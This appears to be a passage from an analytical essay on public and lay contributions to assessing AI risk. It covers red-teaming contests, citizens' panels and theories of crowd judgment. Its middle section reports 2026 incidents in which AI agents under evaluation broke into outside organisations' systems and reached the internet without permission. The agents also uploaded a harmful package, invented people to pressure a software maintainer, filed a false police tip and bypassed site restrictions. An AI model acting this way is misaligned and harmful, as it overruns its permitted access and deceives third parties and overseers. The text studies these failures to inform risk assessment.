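Developers can also ask outsiders to look for faults, an exercise called red-teaming. The best-known public event was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave in 50-minute sessions. In *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, Storchan, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report that participants held 17,469 conversations and succeeded in about 15% of them. The tasks ranged from getting a model to state false arithmetic to making it reveal information it was supposed to protect.

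Developers already knew that their models made mistakes and that users could prompt them to break their rules. The more useful finding was that successful attempts to cause these failures often looked like ordinary requests. Such attempts are hard to screen out, and people might trigger the same failures by accident. All eight models are long out of date.

A larger competition in spring 2025 tested agents, AI systems that can take actions such as sending a message or making a payment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, and that more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, though, and most agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to fool, so a developer could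 not count on the next model to solve the problem.

Anthropic ran a smaller contest in February 2025 that was more relevant to catastrophic risk. It tested constitutional classifiers, a safeguard the company had built to screen conversations for help with weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic had first paid invited testers to look for a single technique that would defeat the safeguard on every forbidden question, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. But that version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and gave the public a week to try to get past the new version on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who took part, four got answers to all eight, and one of the four did it with a single technique.

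The two results are not directly comparable because the versions differed, but the public contest found a weakness in the version that Anthropic was considering for real use. The winners may not count as lay people. Entrants did not need a job in AI, but getting through eight levels takes persistence and skill, and many people who enter such contests have practised on other models.

### Who noticed first in 2026?

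When an AI agent misbehaves on another organisation's systems, that organisation may notice before the people running the agent do, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, and that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

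OpenAI made the connection four days later. An alert on 19 July led its staff to suspicious activity in its own research systems, and the next day they compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing the break-in by then.

Hugging Face was the first to discover the break-in, but OpenAI had seen warning signs well before it happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving each other messages and had reached the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders shut the service down and made repairs, and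 the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The company concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face also found that other companies' safeguards can obstruct defenders. When its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker planning one. The team switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers. OpenAI already had a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access, so it knew that its usual limits could hinder them. It added Hugging Face to the programme after the incident, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

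The disclosures led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, Claude uploaded a harmful package to a public software registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

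That review missed some of the records. Anthropic itself found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have looked at those records so soon without an outside review to prepare for.

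A similar incident occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public also suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff separately discovered the agent's activity when they noticed unusual data leaving their systems.

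In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious behaviour by Claude, which had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on others, some of them run by US government agencies. It says the effects were minimal. One form was a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

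| Affected organisation | When it happened (2026) | When the organisation noticed | When those running the AI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July | 19–20 July, after earlier warning signs |
| Three organisations Claude accessed | From April | Two had not noticed, and Anthropic had not reached the third | 23–24 July |
| Public software project | 25–28 July | When the maintainer refused the code | 28 July |
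| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October, when Anthropic told them | By 7 October |

Hugging Face was well placed to notice because it employs security specialists and the attack involved thousands of actions. The intrusions that Anthropic found were smaller, and the false tip never reached the Philadelphia police. In the Philadelphia and software registry cases, routine screening dealt with the problem without anyone realising that an AI developer's test had gone wrong. Outsiders can see what reaches them, but they usually need the developer's records to trace its source.

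### Which findings bear on catastrophic risk?

Sycophancy and chatbot delusions can ruin individual lives, but they are not catastrophes and bear on catastrophic risk only indirectly. The April 2025 update showed that a model can learn to please the people who rate it while the developer's tests look good. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI fear a more dangerous version of this, in which a capable system learns to appear safe to its assessors. Users caught the flattery because they could see it on their screens, so their success doesn't suggest they would catch a system that hides what it is doing.

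The discovery about long conversations might apply more directly to catastrophic risk. If safeguards against encouraging self-harm weaken after hundreds of messages, safeguards against helping with a weapon might weaken too. The families' evidence does not show that this happens, but it is a good reason for evaluators to test for it.

Most of what people found at DEF CON concerned everyday errors. Anthropic's contest is directly relevant to catastrophic risk because it tested a barrier meant to keep chemical weapons knowledge from people who would misuse it. An analyst who had assumed the barrier would hold should have raised their estimate of the chance that an attacker could get past it. The contest did not test later steps, such as whether an attacker could make the weapon.

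The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage as far as anyone knows, but they provide evidence about whether people would notice and contain an AI's dangerous actions in a possible catastrophe. A risk model might assume that an organisation will usually detect an AI agent that breaks into its systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach in July had detected the break-in. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and they came from a search of Anthropic's own records, but they make that assumption unsafe. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models matters for containment, because defenders who cannot get help from the best models may take longer to stop an attack.

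The findings closest to catastrophic risk came mainly from people with technical skills, or practitioners in the terms used earlier, including security engineers, experienced hackers and a software maintainer. Ordinary users and families found out more about everyday harm, which they had experienced. The member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code is the nearest to an exception, but most people would not know how to open such a file safely.

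## What have citizens' panels and public dialogues on AI contributed?

The people who found the faults described so far had used the AI systems, suffered attacks from them or set out to break them. Members of a citizens' panel usually have no more contact with AI than anyone else, because organisers choose them by lot. These panels have mainly produced preferences about how governments and companies should handle AI. They have sometimes gone beyond the organisers' question, but they have stated very few facts that a risk assessor could use. Organisers have seldom asked them about catastrophe, so their record is weak evidence of what they could contribute.

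### How a citizens' panel works

Governments and other bodies have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar panels worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, which also notes that they are slow and need a lot of resources. In *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the AI Center at EPFL, a federal university of technology in Lausanne, describes each stage of an assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025.

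The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. From these, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177 in a weighted lottery, which gave volunteers from groups that would otherwise be underrepresented a better chance of selection. The weighting matters because volunteers differ from other people. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the assembly. But a lottery can correct only for traits the organisers measure, such as age, education and political leaning. Fewer than 3% of the people who received the letter volunteered, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

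Panel members hear from specialists and question them, talk in small groups with a facilitator, then draft recommendations and vote on them. The Swiss assembly spent its first weekend learning about AI and picking out issues, and its second weekend writing proposals.

*What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) distinguishes representative surveys, which describe a whole population, from deliberative research, which yields reasoned conclusions from a group that resembles it. A panel is too small to replace a survey. If 60% of a 40-member panel supports a proposal, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, even if the panel is a perfect random sample. But a panel shows what people think after they have heard evidence and argued about it. An online ranking exercise falls between a survey and a panel, since a thousand people can take part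 and add their own ideas, but they need not hear any evidence or speak to each other.

### Ranking the risks with OpenAI in 2023

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, asked Americans what they most wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for everyone. According to its report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 people who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region took part over two weeks. The organisers hoped the answers would show which risks developers should build tests for, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

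Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one they preferred. They could also add their own. The final list had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Each statement received a score from 0 to 100 based on how often it won. A score of 67 means that the statement would beat roughly two out of three of the others.

| Statement, in short | Score |
|---|---|
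| **Five highest** | |
| People understand AI and do not over-rely on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and those who develop it are transparent | 63 |
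| **Five lowest** | |
| People do not become too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what the user will agree with | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and need regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Governments scrap the rules and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants had written all of the top five statements. If authorship made no difference, this would happen about three times in a thousand, so participants probably expressed something that the organisers' statements had missed. But broad statements also have an advantage in this kind of vote, because someone worried about fraud and someone worried about bias can both choose "help people", while each may reject the other's more specific concern. This advantage may also help explain the organisers' finding that people cared more about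 good governance than about any particular risk.

The winning statement was about overreliance, which was already a known hazard. OpenAI replied that it had discussed the problem when it released GPT-4, and agreed that the problem needed more thorough evaluation.

The bottom of the list is more revealing, because it includes two problems that became notorious in 2025. Participants gave low priority to emotional attachment to chatbots, which later featured in many of the accounts collected by the Human Line Project. They also gave a low score to the statement about models that repeat what users want to hear, a fault OpenAI later had to correct in GPT-4o. The second result is ambiguous, since the statement seems to be missing a "not" and voters may have rejected what it literally said. The first is clearer. Few people in 2023 had formed a close bond with a chatbot, so their experience carried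 little weight in a vote of the whole population.

Six participants later spoke to OpenAI at a roundtable. One, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which she said had stopped people from learning their way around. She feared AI would do the same to critical thinking and said she could see herself "falling into that same trap". Another worried that AI would eventually make better decisions than people, that governments would come to rely on it, and that people would then lose control of their lives. A third was surprised to learn that he could not teach a chatbot by talking to it.

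OpenAI first responded by describing work already under way, including grants to ten teams designing ways for the public to influence AI. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on what the ten had learned. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own written rules and changed some of the rules. All of this concerned people's preferences. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, which was the closest it came to the test for overreliance that the Collective Intelligence Project had recommended. By then more than two years had passed, and lawsuits and press reports had made the problem public, so the 2023 exercise probably contributed little to the decision.

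### What the Swiss assembly did with the fear of uncontrollable AI

In the questionnaire that EPFL sent out in French-speaking Switzerland before its assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% who were concerned about hacking and other malicious uses and 59% about job losses. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 40% picked the prevention of uncontrolled AI when asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy.

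The assembly deliberated for four days and produced 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. It wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose products permanently destroy jobs, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals addresses AI escaping human control. That fear appears only in the preamble, where members call for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions autonomously.

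The choice of speakers may partly explain this. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, introduced members to the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs and the Swiss projects in the field. Two members of parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation, and another speaker came from CH++, a Swiss technology association. The organisers do not list loss of control among the topics of these talks. Members were still free to raise it, and the question they had to answer was almost completely open. They may have thought it important but beyond the power of Swiss authorities, or they may have had more to say about schools and jobs.

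EPFL also had a stake in the result. One proposal asks for lasting funding for AI research and names EPFL and Apertus, a language model EPFL helped develop, among the possible recipients. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire, so members might well have asked for this funding anyway. On average, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. Nobody in government had promised to respond. The EPFL AI Center offers the proposals as a basis for debate, and Salathé hopes to hold similar events elsewhere in Switzerland.

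### Panels in Britain, Belgium and the United States

The panel that came closest to addressing catastrophic risk met in London in the week of the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies in November 2023 on the dangers of frontier AI. An organisation specialising in lotteries was to select 12 members of the public at random, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* (2023). Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) reports that the panel members went to events held alongside the summit, questioned experts, and watched recordings of the summit's closing session.

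The panel ended up with 11 members, who made seven recommendations at the end of the week (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). These included help for workers who need to retrain, a permanent role for the panel, and a global governing body for AI that would bring citizens together with experts and governments. Members also wanted companies to be transparent, and gave the example of a "black box flight recorder" that investigators could open when something went wrong. When the panel reviewed the week's events, members were glad that the summit's declaration had recognised the importance of AI safety. But they had wanted to hear more about practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, as well as about climate change and the harm that social media already does.

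The people who made this request had heard governments declare a serious danger and wanted to know what anyone would do about it. They did not regard catastrophe as a distraction from present-day problems. Their question is a sensible one for an assessor, who needs to know which barriers exist before estimating how likely they are to fail.

Most of the response to the panel came from people who had attended its presentation. The deputy head of TechUK, a trade association, called it the most important event of his week but noted that some of the recommendations were already part of the debate. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) records that by February 2024 two panel members had spoken at a TechUK conference and the organisers had written a policy briefing.

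The Belgian government had more power to act on its panel's advice. It held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in early 2024 and brought together 60 Belgians, drawn by lot, for three weekends to discuss what the EU should do about AI. They heard speakers from universities and businesses. The Belgian Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) contains their nine messages, on subjects including work, education, economic power, false information and global agreements. Members wrote that AI should help workers without replacing them, and that a few mostly foreign companies held so much power over its development that they could endanger democracy. One member contributed a poem that places AI after TNT and the splitting of the atom.

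Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the event, describes the result in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a vision of what is desirable, not a list of recommendations. This made it harder to check whether officials had acted on it. The timing was also poor. According to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), members presented their conclusions to political decision-makers and companies on 25 May 2024. The Council had given final approval to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, four days earlier.

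Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, think it was never meant to change policy. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they compare it with an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds and argue that the organisers framed both so that members would support what the EU was already doing, such as investing in new technology in partnership with companies. They see nothing wrong with a panel agreeing with existing policy, but they object that these panels gave an appearance of public consent to policy that large technology companies had lobbied heavily over.

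Their criticism fits the timing and vagueness of the Belgian exercise, but it fits less well with some of what members wrote. Members called for Europe to invest in AI, as its governments wanted, but they also said that monopolies in AI could not last, suggested a tax on robots and asked whether the present economic model was viable. Large technology companies were not lobbying for those last three points, so members may have been fairly independent, even if they had less influence.

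The United States has held at least one national assembly on AI, the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, calls it the country's first on AI governance. "High risk" referred to uses with serious consequences for individuals rather than to catastrophes. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI*, the organisers paid the 40 members, who met online over eight days to consider AI in public administration, health care, web search and face recognition.

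California's government ran a much larger exercise in 2026. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes a first stage in which any resident could contribute online and a second in which a smaller group, similar in make-up to the state's workforce, would discuss the results live. More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. The state had asked about AI's impact on jobs and the economy, but *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support as making companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that includes SB 53, a law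 passed in 2025, before the exercise, that requires developers of frontier AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Who decides what a panel discusses?

| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers asked about | Where catastrophic risk came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking exercise with OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 people online, six at a roundtable | Making AI safe for the public | Ten of the 136 statements were about advanced AI |
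| UK People's Panel, 2023 | 11 people for a week | Priorities for governing AI | Members followed the summit and asked for more on weapons of mass destruction |
| US assembly on high-risk AI | 40 people for eight days online | Four present-day uses of AI | Outside the four uses |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people for three weekends | What the EU should do about AI | No message devoted to it |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people for four days | Which AI issues matter most | In the questionnaire but not in the proposals |
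| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 people | Jobs and the economy | Not one of the three main themes |

None of these organisers asked members how an AI catastrophe might happen or how likely it was. A lack of public interest cannot fully explain this omission, because *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

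Organisers often narrow the subject because members have only a few days and officials prefer advice they can use. ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues*, for example, brought 40 people together in Liverpool and Cambridge in September 2024 and divided them into groups on crime, education, health and energy, four of the British government's stated missions. Members worked from a prepared list of topics with an AI expert beside them. They could say a good deal about what would make AI acceptable in a hospital, but someone who thought the government had chosen the wrong missions had no obvious place to say so.

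The exclusions in the 2023 ranking exercise matter more here. Its organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but also any statement they could not act on. One was that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", which a company that builds AI was unlikely to act on. But the statement expresses a clear judgment that the risk is too great, and anyone who holds that view would have found nothing on the list that matched it. The statement might have been unpopular, given how badly the comparison with nuclear weapons did, but nobody can tell because the organisers removed it.

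The exercise otherwise gave concerns about advanced AI fair consideration. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, and the category on AI systems "taking over" or developing survival instincts had the sixth-highest average score. Among the categories about particular risks, it ranked third, behind misuse and unreliable performance.

An agenda can also be formally open but narrow in practice, because members depend on the speakers for most of what they know about the subject. This is less of a problem for a panel on where to build a road, since its members have all used roads. A person who has never heard how a model might deceive its testers is unlikely to propose a safeguard against it. But if the organisers invite someone to explain it, a sceptic can say that they gave members the idea. Inviting speakers who disagree with each other can reduce this difficulty but cannot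 remove it. The citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI that Landemore (2026) proposes with Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* would face the same difficulty.

### Preferences, new questions and facts

These exercises mostly produced preferences, such as members' wishes for a federal office for AI, a retraining fund and a label for human art. Assessors can use such preferences to decide which harms to count and how much risk people might accept, but not to estimate how likely a harm is. Researchers who study public attitudes are usually looking for preferences anyway. Field Reid and colleagues explain that when they write that the public "expect" something, they mean that people think it should be required, not that people predict it will happen.

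In a smaller number of cases, participants broadened the question they were given. The organisers of the 2023 exercise asked which risks to test for, and participants answered that they cared most about who oversees AI and whether people understand it. Neither can be tested by putting questions to a model, so the Collective Intelligence Project widened its recommendations. Californians who were asked about their jobs made demands about liability and safety. The British panel, responding to a summit on AI's dangers, asked for practical safety systems. This broadening is roughly what Wynne and Jasanoff would have predicted. Whether the broader question is also a better one depends on the purpose of the assessment.

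Almost nothing falls into the third class, factual claims that an assessor could check and use. None of the 20 Swiss proposals or seven British recommendations belongs there, although some assume facts, such as that AI is making cybercrime worse. The best candidates are three claims from the other exercises.

The Belgian panel wrote that people in every profession need to keep enough knowledge to take over when an AI system fails, for example during a cyberattack or a power cut. This implies that skills will fade if AI does the work, and that the loss will matter most in an emergency. An assessor could check both points, and they bear directly on whether a society could contain a disaster. The panel was right to raise the issue, which could help an assessor who had overlooked it, but specialists in industrial safety already knew about it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained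 in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away operators' daily practice but still requires them to step in when something unusual happens.

Another candidate is the account of dependence from a woman at the OpenAI roundtable who compared ChatGPT with satellite navigation. She was reporting a change in her own behaviour, which she was well placed to notice. One person's report is weak evidence of how common the change is, but it could have prompted a study at a time when few researchers had measured how chatbots affect people's thinking. The third candidate is the belief of a man at the same roundtable that he could train a chatbot by talking to it. He was wrong, but his mistake was evidence of how users misunderstand chatbots, and a developer's staff may find it hard to guess what a newcomer will believe.

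The other roundtable participant feared that people would hand over more and more decisions until they lost control of their lives. AI researchers take this route to catastrophe seriously, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out a version of it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The participant seems to have reached the idea by thinking about his own situation, which suggests that ordinary people can help identify what might go wrong. But his scenario was not new, because other AI researchers had published similar ones before 2023.

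The simplest explanation for the panels producing so few facts is that few organisers asked for them, and panels asked for recommendations will write those instead. Random selection also tends to miss people with rare knowledge. If one adult in 2,000 works in the control room of a power station, a water plant or something similar, a random panel of 40 would include such a person about one time in 50. Even then, the other members would have to consider that person's knowledge important enough to vote for. Similarly, the people who knew most about emotional attachment to chatbots, which 1,000 Americans ranked so low, were a small minority.

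Panels therefore tend to lose the kind of knowledge that made the Cumbrian farmers useful. To keep it, an organiser could record every factual claim members make in discussion, along with the experience behind it, and pass the claims to specialists whether or not the group endorses them. The transcript may be more useful to a risk assessor than the recommendations. The remarks at the OpenAI roundtable are known only because the Collective Intelligence Project published them.

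### The comparison with solar geoengineering

British researchers have held public discussions about solar geoengineering, another technology that could affect the whole planet and that nobody has used at full scale. It would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Living the Global Social Experiment*, Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski (2013) report what groups of ordinary people in Britain said about it when given time to consider what kind of world it would create.

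Participants would accept the technology only if they could be confident that climate science was a reliable guide, that research could reveal the side effects in advance, that countries would cooperate, and that the technology was compatible with democracy. They doubted that any of these conditions would be met. Some of their doubts were about experiments, because a small trial would not show the effect on the world's weather and a large one would amount to using the technology. Others were about politics. The technology would alter the sky over every country, whether or not its people had agreed, and participants could not see how democratic governments would manage that.

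Whether this counts as knowledge depends on the part of the argument. The doubt about trials is a factual claim, and it holds up well. Alan Robock and colleagues had argued in *Science* in 2010 that researchers could not properly test the method without deploying it at full scale, because the effects of a smaller trial would be too hard to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. The participants had understood this limit on experiments, although they were not the first to see it.

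The claim about democracy is a disputed prediction about institutions. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton and colleagues, 2018), a reply to scholars who had taken up the same argument, maintains that the argument rests on too narrow an idea of democracy and that governments already make joint decisions with global effects through international bodies. No country has tried solar geoengineering, so there is no outcome to settle the dispute. The participants had long experience of politicians but none of anything like this, so by the standards Kahneman and Klein proposed, their confidence is weak evidence about what would happen, and so is the confidence of experts on either side.

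Their question was useful even though their answer was uncertain. A scientist could calculate how far a given quantity of particles would lower the temperature without considering who would decide on the quantity, or what a country might do if it blamed the programme for a drought. Raising these possibilities is hazard identification. Here too, specialists had raised the issue first. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that governance might prove a greater obstacle to geoengineering than science or engineering.

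Framing affected these results as well. Macnaghten had chaired the panel that reviewed the first proposed British field test, in which engineers would have pumped water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre above the ground. Nick Pidgeon, Karen Parkhill and colleagues (2013) held separate workshops about that test. Nearly all participants were willing to let it go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. Asking people about a hose and a balloon is different from asking them about a permanently managed climate. The project's scientists cancelled the test in 2012, amid concerns about a patent application and the lack of rules for such experiments.

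AI panels have come close to the same argument but have not pursued it. The Belgian members' claim that a handful of companies could endanger democracy is partly about who would control a technology that affects everyone. The experts in the 2026 Delphi study shared this concern. A panel might help improve the experts' estimate of the risk by asking questions whose answers assessors can look up, such as which official could order a company to switch off a model, whether the order would reach copies running in other countries, and how long this would take. Agreeing that power is dangerous would not improve the estimate.

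## Can large groups of non-experts judge how likely a catastrophe is?

Some political theorists think that a group much larger than a citizens' panel of a few dozen people can judge hard questions better than specialists, if its members think in different enough ways. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) applied this idea to existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They complained that the people who study these risks are clustered in a few elite universities, depend heavily on money from the very rich, and have mostly worked within a moral outlook that few other people share.

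Much of Cremer and Kemp's case for opening up the field is normative, since everyone would bear the risk. But they also argued that democratic procedures would make predictions more accurate and, if there is a right path, have "the best shot at finding it". This is a bold version of the substantive reason for participation, because they expected a wider group to make better judgments itself, whereas the Cumbrian farmers supplied facts that experts could have used in their own estimates.

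The case for lay judgment of AI risk has relied on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used that result to defend democracy. Landemore also draws on two simpler arguments, one about majority votes and one about averages. None of these three arguments shows that the public can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the public has done worse than specialists on the related questions that researchers have been able to score.

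### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published an argument about majority votes in 1785. Suppose people vote independently on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and adding voters makes it more reliable. When each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time in a group of 11, 84% in a group of 101, and more than 99.9% in a group of 1,001.

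By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less reliable than a single voter when voters are usually wrong. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and larger groups do worse. Condorcet's theorem therefore cannot show that a large group is reliable on a particular question without evidence that its members are right more than half the time on questions of that kind.

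Independence matters just as much. Suppose that 21 of the 101 voters take their answer from the same television programme, which is right 55% of the time, while the other 80 decide for themselves. The majority is now right only about 58% of the time, because the block of 21 nearly always decides the result. If 51 voters follow the programme, they are a majority on their own, and the other 50 votes cannot change the result.

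Few people have first-hand knowledge of how an AI system might help cause a catastrophe, so most people rely on the same news stories, films and company announcements. A poll of thousands may therefore contain far fewer independent judgments than respondents. Specialists have this problem too, since they read the same papers and often know each other. The experts in the 2026 Delphi study saw each other's answers before revising their own.

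A vote on whether a catastrophe will happen is also a poor way to estimate its probability. Suppose the true chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 5%. Every voter who knew this would vote no, and an assessor could not learn of the 5% risk from the unanimous result.

### Averages

Averaging suits probabilities better, because each person can give a number. Page calls the relevant identity the diversity prediction theorem:

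crowd's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The crowd's guess is the average of its members' guesses, and the variance measures how widely those guesses spread around that average. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's guess plus the difference between the crowd's guess and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone gives the variance, the crowd's squared error, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the members' differences from the average cancel out, so the average squared error of the individual guesses equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error.

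The table applies this to three small crowds guessing a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Guesses | Crowd's guess | Average squared error of members | Variance | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 30 | 12 | 168.7 | 164.7 | 4 |
| 1, 5 and 60 | 22 | 868.7 | 724.7 | 144 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 64.7 | 0.7 | 64 |

The crowd in the top row does very well, although nobody in it is close, because one large overestimate offsets two underestimates. Changing the 30 to 60 makes the guesses much more diverse but raises the crowd's error from 4 to 144. Diversity helps only when the errors offset each other. The people in the bottom row might all have read the same article. Their guesses are close together and all too low, so averaging barely reduces the error.

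Since a variance is never negative, a crowd's estimate can't be worse by this measure than its members' estimates are on average, but it can easily be worse than its best member's. Specialists can average their guesses too. The identity is therefore a good reason to combine several people's estimates, but not to ask the public instead of experts. If nobody in a crowd knows how often AI agents escape from test environments, its members may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging even a million of their guesses won't remove that error.

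A further difficulty is that estimates of existential risk can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate probability forecasts but need not be specialists in the subject.

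The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which in effect averages their orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. The identity holds for both probabilities and their logarithms, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer. An analyst would still have to choose between the two averages even if a million members of the public were added to the group.

### Does diversity trump ability?

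Hong and Page's 2004 result is about solving problems. In their model, everyone looks for the best solution to the same problem, and each person has their own search method. One person improves on a starting solution until their method finds nothing better. Someone else then takes over, and the group stops when no member can improve the solution further. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a group picked at random from a large pool will outperform a group of the pool's best individual problem-solvers, a result they summarized as "diversity trumps ability".

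The result follows largely from the conditions. They require that nobody in the pool always finds the best solution alone, but that wherever a search gets stuck short of it, somebody in the pool can take it further. A large enough random group will include a person who can help at each sticking point. The pool must also contain many copies of each kind of problem-solver. If it is big enough, its top performers are identical, so they get stuck in the same places and cannot help each other.

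In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She found a mistake in their theorem and argued that the corrected version was trivial because it compares a group that has all the necessary methods with a group that has only one. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a similar criticism and proposes a similar theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity. It also disputes Landemore's "Numbers Trump Ability" theorem. Landemore argues that larger groups tend to be more diverse, so a decision that includes everyone should be better than one made by a few capable people.

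Even if the theorem is correct, it may not apply to estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In the model, the group makes progress because everyone can tell when one solution is better than another. If a nurse and an AI researcher disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%, neither can tell which estimate is better. Cremer and Kemp wrote that Hong and Page had shown diverse groups to be more accurate, but finding a better solution is a different task from estimating a probability.

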